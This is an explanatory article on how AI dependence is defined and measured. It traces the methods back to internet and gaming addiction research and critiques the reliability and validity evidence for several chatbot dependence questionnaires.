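# Measuring AI Dependence: Lessons from the Flaws of Digital Addiction Research

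## Why the measurement of AI dependence is disputed

AI dependence is use of artificial intelligence that harms a person and that they cannot easily reduce or do without. The term covers quite different problems. Some people keep opening a chatbot despite wanting to stop, some rely on one in place of friends, and some delegate so much thinking to it that their own skills decline. Researchers, regulators and AI companies want to know how many people are affected, but they disagree about how to measure this.

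A 2026 survey shows why AI dependence is hard to measure. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 33% of them used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI companionship changes people's social lives, or something else explains the link.

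The 33% is also not a count of dependent people. It groups someone who chats with a bot now and then with someone who talks to little else, and it doesn't show whether either has tried to stop or been harmed. According to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), a staff report from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, Gallup used nonprobability online samples in 14 of the 16 countries. Because respondents there were not randomly selected, the percentages may not hold for young people in general.

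Experiments can give stronger evidence about cause. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group ended up slightly less lonely. But 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, so the result applies to everyday assistants and doesn't establish how AI friends affect lonely teenagers. Loneliness is also different from dependence, which researchers have long struggled to measure.

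### From internet addiction to chatbot addiction

The psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg made up "Internet Addiction Disorder" in 1995 as a prank on colleagues, according to Harvard Magazine's *Cyberholics Anonymous* (1997). He described it in the style of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), the handbook of American psychiatry, and included "voluntary or involuntary typing movements" among the symptoms. Colleagues responded with confessions. Goldberg then founded an Internet Addiction Support Group, and hundreds of self-described addicts came forward.

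By 1997 a clinic near Boston was treating people for internet addiction. Its founder, Maressa Hecht Orzack, and others guessed that about 4% of the 20 million Americans then online might be addicted. They based the guess on rates of alcoholism, without measuring internet users.

Kimberly Young of the University of Pittsburgh at Bradford made the first serious attempt to measure internet addiction in *Internet Addiction*, a paper presented in 1996. Young started with the DSM's ten criteria for pathological gambling, dropped two that did not seem to fit, and turned the rest into eight yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you stay on-line longer than originally intended?" Anyone who answered yes to five or more was classed as a "Dependent", a cutoff also taken from the gambling diagnosis.

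Young recruited participants through newspaper advertisements, campus flyers, web searches for "Internet addiction" and online support groups, including the Internet Addiction Support Group. The study classified 396 people as Dependents and 100 as Non-Dependents. Some Dependents described failing at university or neglecting their children. Recruiting this way can find people with serious problems, but it cannot show how common those problems are. Young also acknowledged that the questionnaire's validity still needed study.

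Official recognition came through video games in 2013, when the American Psychiatric Association put "internet gaming disorder" into its manual, the DSM-5, as a condition needing more research. *Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder* lists the disorder's nine criteria. A person who meets five of them within twelve months qualifies for a tentative diagnosis, according to *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys*, which traces the criteria to substance use and gambling disorders.

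The World Health Organization (WHO) went further in 2019 and recognised "gaming disorder" as a full diagnosis in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11). WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* define it by impaired control over gaming, growing priority of gaming over other activities, and continued gaming despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair the person's life, normally for at least a year.

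| Symptom | Young's internet questionnaire (1996) | DSM-5 internet gaming disorder (2013) | ICD-11 gaming disorder (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Needing more and more of it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distress when cutting down | Yes | Yes | No |
| Failed attempts to cut down | Yes | Yes | Under impaired control |
| Staying on longer than intended | Yes | No | Under impaired control |
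| Lying about use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Escaping from bad moods | Yes | Yes | No |
| Losing interest in other activities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continuing despite harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Damage to relationships, work or education | Yes | Yes | Yes, and required |

The most important difference is whether a diagnosis requires impairment. Under the DSM-5, a gamer can meet five criteria, enough for a diagnosis, without any damage to work or relationships, whereas the ICD-11 requires such damage. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the WHO's emphasis on impairment sets a higher bar for diagnosis. It also describes a split over whether the diagnosis should exist. Most clinically minded psychiatrists and psychologists supported it, while opponents, many of them media psychologists, thought the evidence was too weak.

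Meanwhile, researchers adapted the symptom lists to smartphones and social media, and then to chatbots. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) traces the origins of several AI questionnaires. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale draws on the DSM-5's addiction criteria, a six-item scale for conversational AI adapts the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, and the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale borrows from work on smartphones and social media. Tran and colleagues name six symptoms that the ChatGPT scale covers, five of which (preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, loss of control and changing one's mood) were already in Young's questionnaire thirty years ago.

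*Teens, Screens and Well-Being* (Orben, 2019) describes a cycle in which people worry about one technology until a newer one takes its place. Research on AI dependence is growing as that cycle would suggest. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) found 37 studies of problematic AI use in a July 2025 search. Three dated from 2023, 13 from 2024 and 21 from the part of 2025 before the search. Almost all were surveys, and more than half recruited college or university students.

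Neither diagnostic manual includes a chatbot disorder. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* treats chatbots as an emerging area of study alongside the recognised diagnoses for gambling and gaming. Researchers still disagree about whether "addiction" is the right word. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) argues that it is but acknowledges critics who see too little evidence of impairment.

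### Three criticisms

Critics of digital addiction research have three main complaints, and all of them apply to AI.

One reason for the dispute is that the questionnaires may not measure addiction. Of Young's Dependents, 54% had no desire to cut down, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were struggling to control themselves. Lying about gaming and playing to escape one's problems both count towards the DSM-5 diagnosis, yet Musetti and colleagues note that these are also common among keen gamers who have no addiction. AI adds a further complication because people use chatbots for such different things. Tran and colleagues point out that someone who uses a chatbot heavily to work faster can get the same "problematic use" score as someone who uses it to cope with loneliness.

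Another complaint is that most studies ask people to remember how long they spent on a device, and their answers do not match the device's logs. In Young's study, Dependents estimated that they spent 38.5 hours a week online for pleasure, while Non-Dependents estimated 4.9 hours. Many of the Dependents had joined the study because they already believed they were addicted.

The remaining complaint is that researchers analyzing a big survey can define "use" and "well-being", and adjust for other factors, in so many ways that they can reach opposite findings about screen time from the same data.

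### What makes a measure credible

Psychologists call the thing they want to measure a construct. Dependence is a construct that nobody can observe directly, so researchers infer it from people's answers or behaviour.

Reliability is how consistent a measure is. The usual statistic for questionnaires is Cronbach's alpha, which normally falls between 0 and 1 and is high when people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. Tran and colleagues gave a 12-item dependency scale to 386 Spanish users of AI models and got a good alpha of 0.89. But a high alpha doesn't show that the items measure dependence, because twelve rewordings of "I like my chatbot" would also get one.

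Consistency over time is harder to achieve. Musetti and colleagues cite a study of gaming disorder by Hong and colleagues in which the diagnosis changed within a year for 60.4% of the people who had it, although the overall rate did not change significantly. Some of those people may have got better, and the sample included many mild cases, but the overall rate can stay steady even when many of the people diagnosed are different.

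Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Researchers look for several kinds of evidence:

- Content validity asks whether the questions cover the construct. Gallup's survey had a measure of "digital attachment", which combined time on a favourite platform, going online in bed at night and feeling lost without a phone. That may be fine for attachment. As a measure of dependence it would fall short, since none of the three is about harm or failed attempts to stop.
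- Convergent validity asks whether the score goes up and down with other measures of similar things. People who scored high on Tran and colleagues' scale also tended to score high on a short internet addiction test. This is some reassurance, though not much if the older test has the same faults as the new one.
- Discriminant validity asks whether the score is distinct from measures of other things. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), researchers gave the same people a "problematic use" scale and an "AI dependence" scale. They had to drop two questions from the first, on irritability without access and on failed attempts to cut down, because the second already covered them. Two scales with different names were partly asking about the same symptoms.
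- Predictive validity asks whether the score forecasts something that matters. If students with high scores in September fail more exams the following June than equally able classmates, the score has some. A survey that questions people only once cannot test this, and most of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed were of that kind.

Much of this evidence consists of correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If dependence scores and loneliness correlate at 0.3, they share 9% of their variation. In *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of the same thesis, Orben analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.06. In samples this large, even much weaker correlations are "statistically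 significant", which means only that chance alone would rarely produce them.

Counting dependent people also requires a cut-off score, and any cut-off misclassifies some people. When a condition is rare, even a fairly good test can badly inflate the count. Suppose 10,000 people fill in a questionnaire and 200 of them, or 2%, are dependent. If the questionnaire identifies 90% of those 200, it finds 180 and misses 20 (false negatives). If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, it adds 490 false positives. The researchers would then report 670 dependent people, a prevalence of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Nearly three quarters of the people flagged would not be dependent.

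Some cut-offs cannot show how many people are dependent on AI. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* labels a score "high" if it falls in the top quarter of the study's own sample, so about a quarter of that sample will be "high" however healthy its members are. The paper describes the scale as a screening and awareness tool, not a diagnosis, but a headline could easily omit that distinction.

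### Who wants the numbers

How much these errors matter depends on who is using the measure. An AI company that wants to know whether a new model makes users more dependent than the old one needs a quick measure that it can apply to both in the same way. Because the company only needs the difference between the models, it can accept a test that flags too many people, provided the test does so equally for both.

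A regulator has to be stricter, because it needs the actual number of people affected across every company's products and evidence that the products caused the harm. The choice of label can change that number a lot. *Predictive power of the DSM-5 criteria for internet use disorder* cites estimates that 7.02% of people worldwide have an internet use disorder of some kind and that 1.96–3.05% of adolescents have gaming disorder. These figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different conditions in different groups, but a regulator would have no good reason to choose either as a guide to chatbots.

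Clinicians need to know whether a particular patient needs help. A population average is of little use for that, and missing a case can do harm. The Digital Wellness Lab, which worked with Gallup, has also released PIMU-11, a clinical screening tool for problematic media use that its report *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, & France Use AI Chatbots* mentions among the lab's achievements. Some false positives are acceptable in a tool like this if a proper assessment follows. An online survey that used the same tool without a follow-up assessment would count every false positive as a case.

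Many users already worry about their dependence on AI. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a US poll in which 39% of people who use AI language models said they were becoming overly dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves. These people were judging themselves without an agreed threshold, and may have been too harsh or too lenient. Worried users would benefit more from knowing whether people with similar habits lose any skill over time, and whether cutting back helps.

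## Defining dependence apart from heavy use

To count dependent users, researchers first have to define what separates them from enthusiastic ones. Hours of use are not enough, because a translator may be content to have a chatbot open all day, while a student who uses one for forty minutes a night may be desperate to stop. The debate over "ChatGPT addiction" is largely about whether existing studies can distinguish between these two kinds of user.

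### The case against "ChatGPT addiction"

By early 2025, researchers had developed at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all based on the criteria for substance use disorder. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues that an addiction label needs convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, which means observable damage to work, study, health or relationships. It concludes that research on chatbots lacks robust evidence of this kind, and warns that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

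None of the four is enough on its own. Someone who stays up late with a chatbot and is tired the next day has suffered a negative consequence, but may have freely chosen to stay up and would do so again. Someone who can't break a habit of asking a chatbot about the weather has impaired control but no real problem. A depressed person who uses a chatbot is in distress, but the distress may be unrelated to the chatbot.

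The argument predates chatbots. Joël Billieux, one of the three critics, co-wrote the 2015 paper *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?*, and Daniel Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2017. As Dagnino and colleagues summarise the objection, people can have the symptoms on an addiction checklist without any real impairment in their lives, unlike people with severe drug or alcohol problems.

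Critics call the usual method the "confirmatory approach". A researcher takes the criteria for substance use disorder, replaces the substance with a new activity and counts the people who say yes. This method can hardly show that the activity is not addictive, because the questions are based on the assumption that it is.

### Symptoms that keen users share

Many of these questionnaires are based on the psychologist Mark Griffiths's "components model", which lists six features of addiction: salience (preoccupation), tolerance (needing more and more), mood modification (including escape from bad moods), relapse (failed attempts to cut down), withdrawal (distress when cutting down) and conflict (damage to relationships, work or study). All six were already in Young's questionnaire, but Griffiths renamed some of them.

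John Charlton surveyed computer users and found that these features do not all go together. Charlton used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. Preoccupation, tolerance and euphoria formed one group, which Charlton called "engagement". Conflict, withdrawal, relapse and lost opportunities formed another, "addiction". Charlton and Ian Danforth later found the same split among gamers. Researchers now call the addiction group "core" criteria and the engagement group "peripheral" criteria. A person who meets only the peripheral criteria, for example by thinking about a game all day and wanting to play more, may simply love the game.

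Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, tested the split for social media use. They gave the two most popular questionnaires to 2,761 pupils in Valencia and Madrid, who were nearly 15 on average. On both questionnaires, a model with separate core and peripheral scores fitted the answers better than one with a single addiction score. Pupils with high core scores were more depressed, anxious and lonely. Higher peripheral scores went with less of all three and with more satisfaction with life.

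That last result suggests that a pupil who thinks about Instagram constantly, but has no trouble stopping and no arguments about it at home, tends to be doing fine. It does not show that craving more social media is good for teenagers in general, because the model compared pupils with similar core scores. The peripheral score also rested on only two questions per questionnaire, and because core and peripheral scores tend to rise together, a model that includes both can exaggerate how much they differ.

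In a later study of 190,335 people aged 11 to 15 in 40 countries, reported in Diari València's *UV debunks myth about social media*, thinking about social media and wanting more of it were again poor signs of a problem. Víctor Ciudad-Fernández, who led the study, told the newspaper that one teenager may be losing control while another with the same score is enjoying a hobby: "both are labeled the same, and that doesn't make sense". *Core vs. peripheral*, by Ciudad-Fernández, Zarco-Alpuente and colleagues, followed adolescents over time and found that core criteria predicted worse mental health. Much of this evidence comes from one network of researchers, including two of the three who wrote the "AIholic" critique, although *The Swedish version of the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale* found the same split among Swedish adolescents.

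Other evidence suggests that the distinction matters less than its supporters think. Ballou and Van Rooij (2021), in *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming*, gave five gaming questionnaires to 424 Dutch and Flemish gamers. If peripheral questions only measure enthusiasm, leaving them out should strengthen the link between gaming scores and poor well-being, but it made no meaningful difference. The best single predictor of low well-being was a question they had classed as peripheral, about gaming to escape problems. They suspect that it partly identifies people who have problems to escape from. Weekly hours of play had little or no association with well-being.

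These findings are compatible because questions that most keen gamers answer with a yes barely change how gamers rank against each other, and so barely affect a correlation, but can still push many people over a cut-off. Ballou and Van Rooij cite a sample in which 77.3% of respondents met the preoccupation criterion. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues mention a more extreme example, a satirical study whose addiction questionnaire classed 69% of participants as addicted to spending time offline with their friends. So the peripheral criteria most distort estimates of how many people are dependent, which is what regulators want to know about AI.

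### Users who say they can't stop

Karen Shen of the University of British Columbia (UBC) and colleagues replied directly to the critics in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, which they presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction. They agree that researchers should not label ordinary habits as disorders. But they argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed also harms people, and that researchers should check for such problems by looking at what users say about their own lives.

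Researchers analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments from 14 forums in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. Of the 197 that mentioned symptoms, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse and 19% withdrawal. One user had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but still couldn't quit. Another spent whole days on role-play at the expense of schoolwork. A third kept reinstalling a chatbot app, could no longer enjoy old hobbies, and said only the chats relieved their stress.

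The paper sorts the cases by what drew people in. The largest group, with 125 cases, had become absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. Another 86 had formed strong attachments to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and 13 could not stop asking chatbots questions. Few users described needing more and more time, which is the usual sense of tolerance. More often, they had started holding several conversations at once or using chatbots for a wider range of tasks. This gives researchers another reason to be wary of tolerance questions written for drugs.

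These accounts are hard to dismiss as enthusiasm because they describe what the critics said was missing: failed attempts to stop, distress and damage to daily life. But the researchers searched for posts with words such as "addiction" and "hooked", and kept only those whose writers said they had the problem themselves. No clinician examined the writers, and nobody checked school records or spoke to family members. Even in this group, only 63 of the 334 entries mentioned conflict, the symptom closest to functional impairment, although a short post can easily leave it out. Like Young's recruits from online support groups, these users show that serious problems exist, but not how common they are.

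It also can't show what caused the problem. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), UBC's announcement of the study, suggested that chatbots' ability to grant almost any request is fuelling addiction. That may well be right, but people's explanations of their own habits are a weak test of it.

Other writers who worry about chatbot addiction concede more to the critics than their titles suggest. Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, admit that fears of ChatGPT addiction lack sufficient evidence. They use "addiction" to mean a tendency towards dependent behaviour, without applying formal diagnostic criteria, and stress that relying on ChatGPT for companionship does not inherently lead to addiction. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) compares free chatbots to a drug pusher's free samples, but acknowledges that many people use drugs without becoming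 addicted.

Shen and colleagues have shown that some users describe real harm, while Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux doubt that the research justifies an addiction label. Both can be right if real cases exist but the available questionnaires can't identify them.

### One word for several problems

Researchers use "dependence" to mean different things. In a review published in July 2026, Dagnino and colleagues selected 37 studies from 1,664 records. Nearly half of the studies were from China. The reviewers found a 2025 paper stating that AI dependency is now recognised as a form of behavioural addiction, while another paper from that year said that dependence generally does not reach the severity of addiction. Eight of the 37 studies did not define what they were studying.

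The reviewers sorted the rest into three strands. The first treats the problem as behavioural addiction or compulsive use. The second covers cognitive overreliance, where people hand over so much of their thinking to AI that they lose skill or accept wrong answers. The third covers psychological and emotional dependence, including relationships with chatbots. A study can belong to more than one strand.

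The reviewers found that a study's questions often did not match its definition of dependence. Of the six studies that set out to examine emotional dependence, four measured it with questions about addiction symptoms, and only one used questions mainly about the emotional bond. One study of companion chatbots even took seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction.

Other questionnaires combine these different things into a single score. One asked students whether they found it difficult to stop using ChatGPT, whether ChatGPT was "like an intimate friend", and whether they always preferred it for finding information. The first question is about control and the second is about attachment, but a yes to the third could just mean that the student finds ChatGPT useful.

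A broad definition can also include many people. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* treats difficulty controlling use, emotional dependence, social dependence and handing thinking over to AI as features of the same condition. It found that about 38% of respondents had at least mild "maladaptive use". The researchers then put 30 at-risk students through a six-month exercise programme, after which 83.3% returned to "normal" use. Without a comparison group, it is unclear whether the exercise helped or whether students chosen for their high scores would have scored lower the second time anyway.

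Dagnino and colleagues want to keep the addiction criteria, since several studies report compulsive patterns, but they think the criteria are incomplete. A gambling machine does not adapt to the player's mood or simulate empathy, so researchers who adapted questions from gambling never had to ask whether someone prefers the machine to other people. The questionnaires can therefore classify too many keen users as dependent and overlook people with a different sort of problem.

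The review also defends ordinary reliance. People have long relied on calculators and search engines for routine work, and delegating to AI can be just as productive. In the reviewers' view, use becomes problematic when it produces functional impairment, loss of control or distress. Any one of these is enough, whereas the "AIholic" critique requires all of its criteria to be met for an addiction. A student who is distressed about using a chatbot, but whose grades, sleep and friendships are fine, could have problematic use by the first standard and would not have an addiction by the second. If researchers don't say which rule they follow, their results can't be compared.

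### Whether attachment implies harm

Many questionnaires treat a strong bond with an AI as a bad sign in itself. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the bond without assuming that it is good or bad. They interviewed 52 people in China who were emotionally involved with an AI, developed a questionnaire from the interviews, and tested it on 673 Chinese users with an average age of 23. The resulting Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) has 20 questions in four groups: whether the relationship feels genuine, anxiety about losing it, how much the user confides in and cares for the AI, and romantic intimacy.

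Scores on the HAABI, a measure of bonding with AI, correlated 0.53 with "AI-related flourishing" but only 0.27 with daily time spent with the AI. Bonding therefore shared 28% of its variation with flourishing and 7% with time (the squares of the correlations), so hours of use appear to be a poor guide to how attached someone is.

The figure for flourishing is weaker evidence than it seems that chatbots are good for the people who love them. The researchers took a standard questionnaire about how well a person's life is going and reworded it to ask how people felt after interacting with their AI. One item reads "Interacting with this AI makes me feel more optimistic about the future." It isn't surprising that people attached to an AI say it makes them feel good. Someone who had dropped every friend for a chatbot could agree with all eight statements. HAABI scores also correlated 0.54 with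 anxious attachment to the AI, such as often wanting it to express intimacy and commitment, so people with stronger bonds tended to report more anxiety as well as more good feeling.

The study provides no evidence that attached users were harmed, but it can't rule out harm either, because it collected all its data at one time and didn't measure how well they were sleeping, working or getting on with other people.

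Charlton and Danforth placed withdrawal among the core criteria, but it is hard to apply to companion chatbots. Of the 52 people interviewed, 33 described bad reactions when the AI became unavailable or lost its memory of them. An addiction questionnaire would record these reactions as withdrawal. But *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* points out that distress after the sudden loss of a digital support may be an expected response, akin to grief. Distress at losing access to a companion chatbot is therefore evidence of attachment, and showing compulsion requires further evidence.

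### Three users with the same hours

Suppose that three people, all invented, each spend three hours a day with a chatbot.

Marta is a student who role-plays with fictional characters late into the night. She has deleted the app four times and reinstalled it every time, and she has failed two courses since the autumn.

Deniz talks to the same AI companion every evening, more than he did a year ago, and often thinks about it at work. He would be miserable if the company shut it down. He also sleeps well, sees his friends every week and has never wanted to cut down.

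Owen is an analyst who hands most of his calculations to a chatbot and passes on the results unchecked. Two of his recent reports contained mistakes that he would once have caught, but neither he nor anyone else has noticed them yet.

Each of them fills in a six-question addiction scale, with answers from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often):

| Question about | Marta | Deniz | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
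| Salience | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Tolerance | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Mood modification | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Relapse | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Withdrawal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Conflict | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total (out of 30) | 27 | 19 | 11 |

With a cut-off of 18, the scale classifies Marta and Deniz as addicted and Owen as not addicted. Dropping salience and tolerance, as Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues recommend, leaves Marta with 18 points out of 20, Deniz with 10 and Owen with 6. That is an improvement, but Deniz still gets eight of his ten points because his companion cheers him up and he would hate to lose it. Marta differs from him mainly in relapse and conflict.

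No set of questions from this scale will identify Owen as dependent. He gives conflict a 1 because he doesn't know that the chatbot has damaged his work. Someone would have to check his reports or watch him do a calculation without the chatbot to detect the damage. A log of hours wouldn't show whether any of the three users is dependent.

### What would count as dependence, and what would not

AI dependence is an umbrella term for several kinds of dependence, and it requires both harm and difficulty cutting down on AI or doing without it. Heavy use alone is not enough to count as dependence. Researchers should measure each kind separately because a person can have one kind or several.

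Compulsive use is use that continues despite harm and against the person's own wish to cut down. If someone decides to use AI less and is still doing so months later, that is good evidence that their use is not compulsive. Evidence that their use does no harm would also rule it out. A person who has never tried to cut down is harder to judge, because they have had no chance to fail. Someone whose work and friendships are collapsing but who doesn't want to stop is harder still. Strictly, their use is not compulsive because they have no wish to cut down, and researchers should record the functional impairment separately instead of stretching the definition.

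Emotional attachment is a felt bond with an AI system. A user who would happily switch to another chatbot that worked as well is not attached. Attachment counts as dependence only if the person can't easily do without the AI and the bond is harming them, for instance by displacing friends they still want to see. Steady sleep, work and friendships over several months would be evidence against dependence, as would distress that fades after an interruption in use. From what is known about Deniz, he is attached but not dependent.

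Overreliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong, or delegating so much that one's own skill declines. To rule it out, researchers have to test whether the person catches the AI's mistakes and can still do the task unaided about as well as before. A person's claim to always check the output is not enough, because someone who overrelies on AI might say the same. Heavy delegation alone does not show overreliance either. A manager who never learned to code and has an AI write small programs has lost no skill, and is not overrelying on the AI if they test the programs and reject the faulty ones.

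## Testing a dependence questionnaire

Most studies of AI dependence rely on questionnaires. The developers of these questionnaires usually describe them as "valid and reliable", based on a standard series of statistical tests. A questionnaire can pass most of these tests without measuring dependence, and researchers sometimes call one valid even though it has failed.

Four questionnaires measure AI dependence in different ways. Yu, Chen and Yang's Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (2024) adds up the answers to 11 questions about addiction symptoms into one score. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CAIDS, a 20-question scale for Chinese college students. The LLM-D12, which Tran and colleagues translated into Spanish, has six questions on "instrumental dependency" (relying on AI for tasks and decisions) and six on "relationship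 dependency" (relying on it for company). *Generative artificial intelligence dependency* (Goh, 2025) presents an 11-question scale covering preoccupation, withdrawal and negative consequences.

### Writing and grouping the questions

Researchers start by deciding what dependence includes, then write more questions than they will need. For CAIDS, Chen and colleagues asked 64 students to rate their own dependence on conversational AI from 1 to 9, and interviewed the 31 who scored above the average of 7.88. They then wrote 51 questions on eight themes, drawing on the interviews and on older questionnaires about internet, gaming and smartphone addiction. One theme was "cognitive outsourcing", or handing one's thinking to AI, which they thought earlier scales had neglected.

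Interviews like these can reveal problems that a researcher wouldn't have thought of. But the team interviewed only students who felt highly dependent, so it couldn't learn which experiences set them apart from students who use AI just as much and feel fine.

The next step is exploratory factor analysis, which groups related questions. The researchers gave the 51 questions to 547 students and removed those that fitted no group well or fitted several. Twenty questions remained in four groups: uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impact. Cognitive outsourcing and relapse no longer had their own groups, although relapse had started with eight questions and is the symptom closest to compulsive use.

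Factor analysis groups the questionnaire's items, and the researchers then name the groups. The "uncontrollability" group combines salience and tolerance, but Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fournier and colleagues suggesting that these are peripheral rather than core signs of problematic social media use. A student who uses AI constantly and wants to use it more could therefore score high on uncontrollability without having tried to stop.

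### A worked example from Turkey

In *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026) gave a Turkish translation of the 11-question ChatGPT scale to 301 adults recruited through social media and university networks. They concluded that the translation was valid and reliable.

The evidence for reliability was a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, which most researchers would call excellent. If all the questions vary about equally, alpha depends on only two things, the number of questions (k) and the average correlation between them (r):

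α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 11 questions and an alpha of 0.91, the formula becomes 0.91 = 11r / (1 + 10r). Multiplying out gives 0.91 + 9.1r = 11r, so r = 0.91 / 1.9, or about 0.48. The 55 correlations that Tiring and İslamoğlu published average 0.51, which is close.

An average correlation of 0.48 is respectable but much less impressive than an alpha of 0.91 sounds. Alpha also rises with the number of questions, so adding another 11 of the same quality would raise it to 0.95. The formula doesn't take into account what the questions are about.

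A high alpha doesn't show that the questions measure a single thing. In the Turkish data, the average correlation is 0.55 among the first four questions and 0.72 among questions 5 to 10, but only 0.39 between the two groups. The scale may be measuring two related things, which a single total would hide.

Confirmatory factor analysis can test this. The researchers specify a structure in advance, in this case a single factor behind all 11 answers, and use several measures of fit to check how well it reproduces the relationships between the answers. CFI and TLI compare this structure with one in which the answers are unrelated, and higher values are better. RMSEA and SRMR measure the remaining error, so lower values are better.

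| Measure of fit | Common standard | Turkish ChatGPT scale | CAIDS | Spanish LLM-D12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | At least 0.90 | 0.819 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| TLI | At least 0.90 | 0.774 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| RMSEA | At most 0.08 | 0.178 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| SRMR | At most 0.08 | 0.107 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The Turkish scale misses all four standards, and its RMSEA is more than twice the limit. Tiring and İslamoğlu describe the fit as "weak to moderate" but still call the structure acceptable. They also used the same 301 people for the exploratory and confirmatory analyses. That should have made the confirmatory test easier to pass, because any chance pattern in the exploratory data would appear again.

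The abstract also reports the wrong chi-square, a measure of total misfit, for the confirmatory analysis. It gives 2319.736 with 55 degrees of freedom, but a one-factor model of eleven questions has 44. The questions provide 66 variances and covariances (11 × 12 / 2), and the model estimates 22 numbers from them, a loading and an error variance for each question. A model in which the questions are unrelated estimates only the 11 variances, which leaves 55 degrees of freedom. The results section gives the same 2319.736 for Bartlett's test, which checks whether the questions are related at all.

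The other figures confirm this. Dividing 1 − TLI by 1 − CFI gives the ratio of the baseline model's degrees of freedom to the tested model's. That ratio is 0.226 / 0.181, or 1.25, which matches 55 / 44. The RMSEA and the sample size give an estimate of the correct chi-square, 0.178² × 44 × 300 + 44, or about 460. A well-fitting model would have a chi-square near 44, so the misprint makes the fit look worse than it was, but the fit was still bad.

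The 11 questions may still be useful despite these problems. Tiring and İslamoğlu suggest that future studies try two factors, and the correlations support this. A bigger problem is that the average answer was about 1.6, where 1 is the lowest possible. Few participants can have been severely dependent, so the study could hardly show whether the scale can be used to identify such people.

The Spanish LLM-D12 did better but missed two of the standards. Tran and colleagues argue that RMSEA can be misleadingly high in models with few degrees of freedom. But their model had 53, and its RMSEA was 0.10, above the 0.08 they had used as an example of poor fit when planning their sample size.

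Their analysis makes a more convincing case for measuring reliance on AI for tasks separately from reliance on it for company. Two factors fitted the answers far better than one, and the two shared only 32% of their variation. This doesn't show that either kind of reliance is harmful. None of the 12 questions asks whether people have failed to cut down or whether AI has damaged their work or health, and the scale's developers do not assume that dependency is a dysfunction.

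### Circular validation

Once the structure is settled, researchers check whether the score correlates with other measures as expected. They usually compare a new dependence scale with an older one. Tiring and İslamoğlu compared theirs with a five-question AI dependence scale and found a correlation of 0.52. Goh used an existing AI addiction scale, and the CAIDS team used a social media addiction scale.

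Checking a new scale against an older one is circular if nobody has independently validated the older one, because two scales with the same faults will still agree. To avoid this, researchers have to compare scores with evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as a clinician's interview or a student's exam results.

The tests can also be too easy to pass. Tiring and İslamoğlu used the correlation with the five-question scale as evidence that the two scales measured similar things. They then ran further tests on the same scales to show that they were distinct. With 301 participants, any correlation from about 0.12 (weak) to about 0.8 (strong) would have passed both kinds of test.

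Goh's evidence that the scale is distinct came from comparing it with the Big Five personality traits, but few people would confuse AI dependence with a trait such as extraversion. Distinguishing it from enthusiasm for AI, general internet addiction or depression would be harder and more informative.

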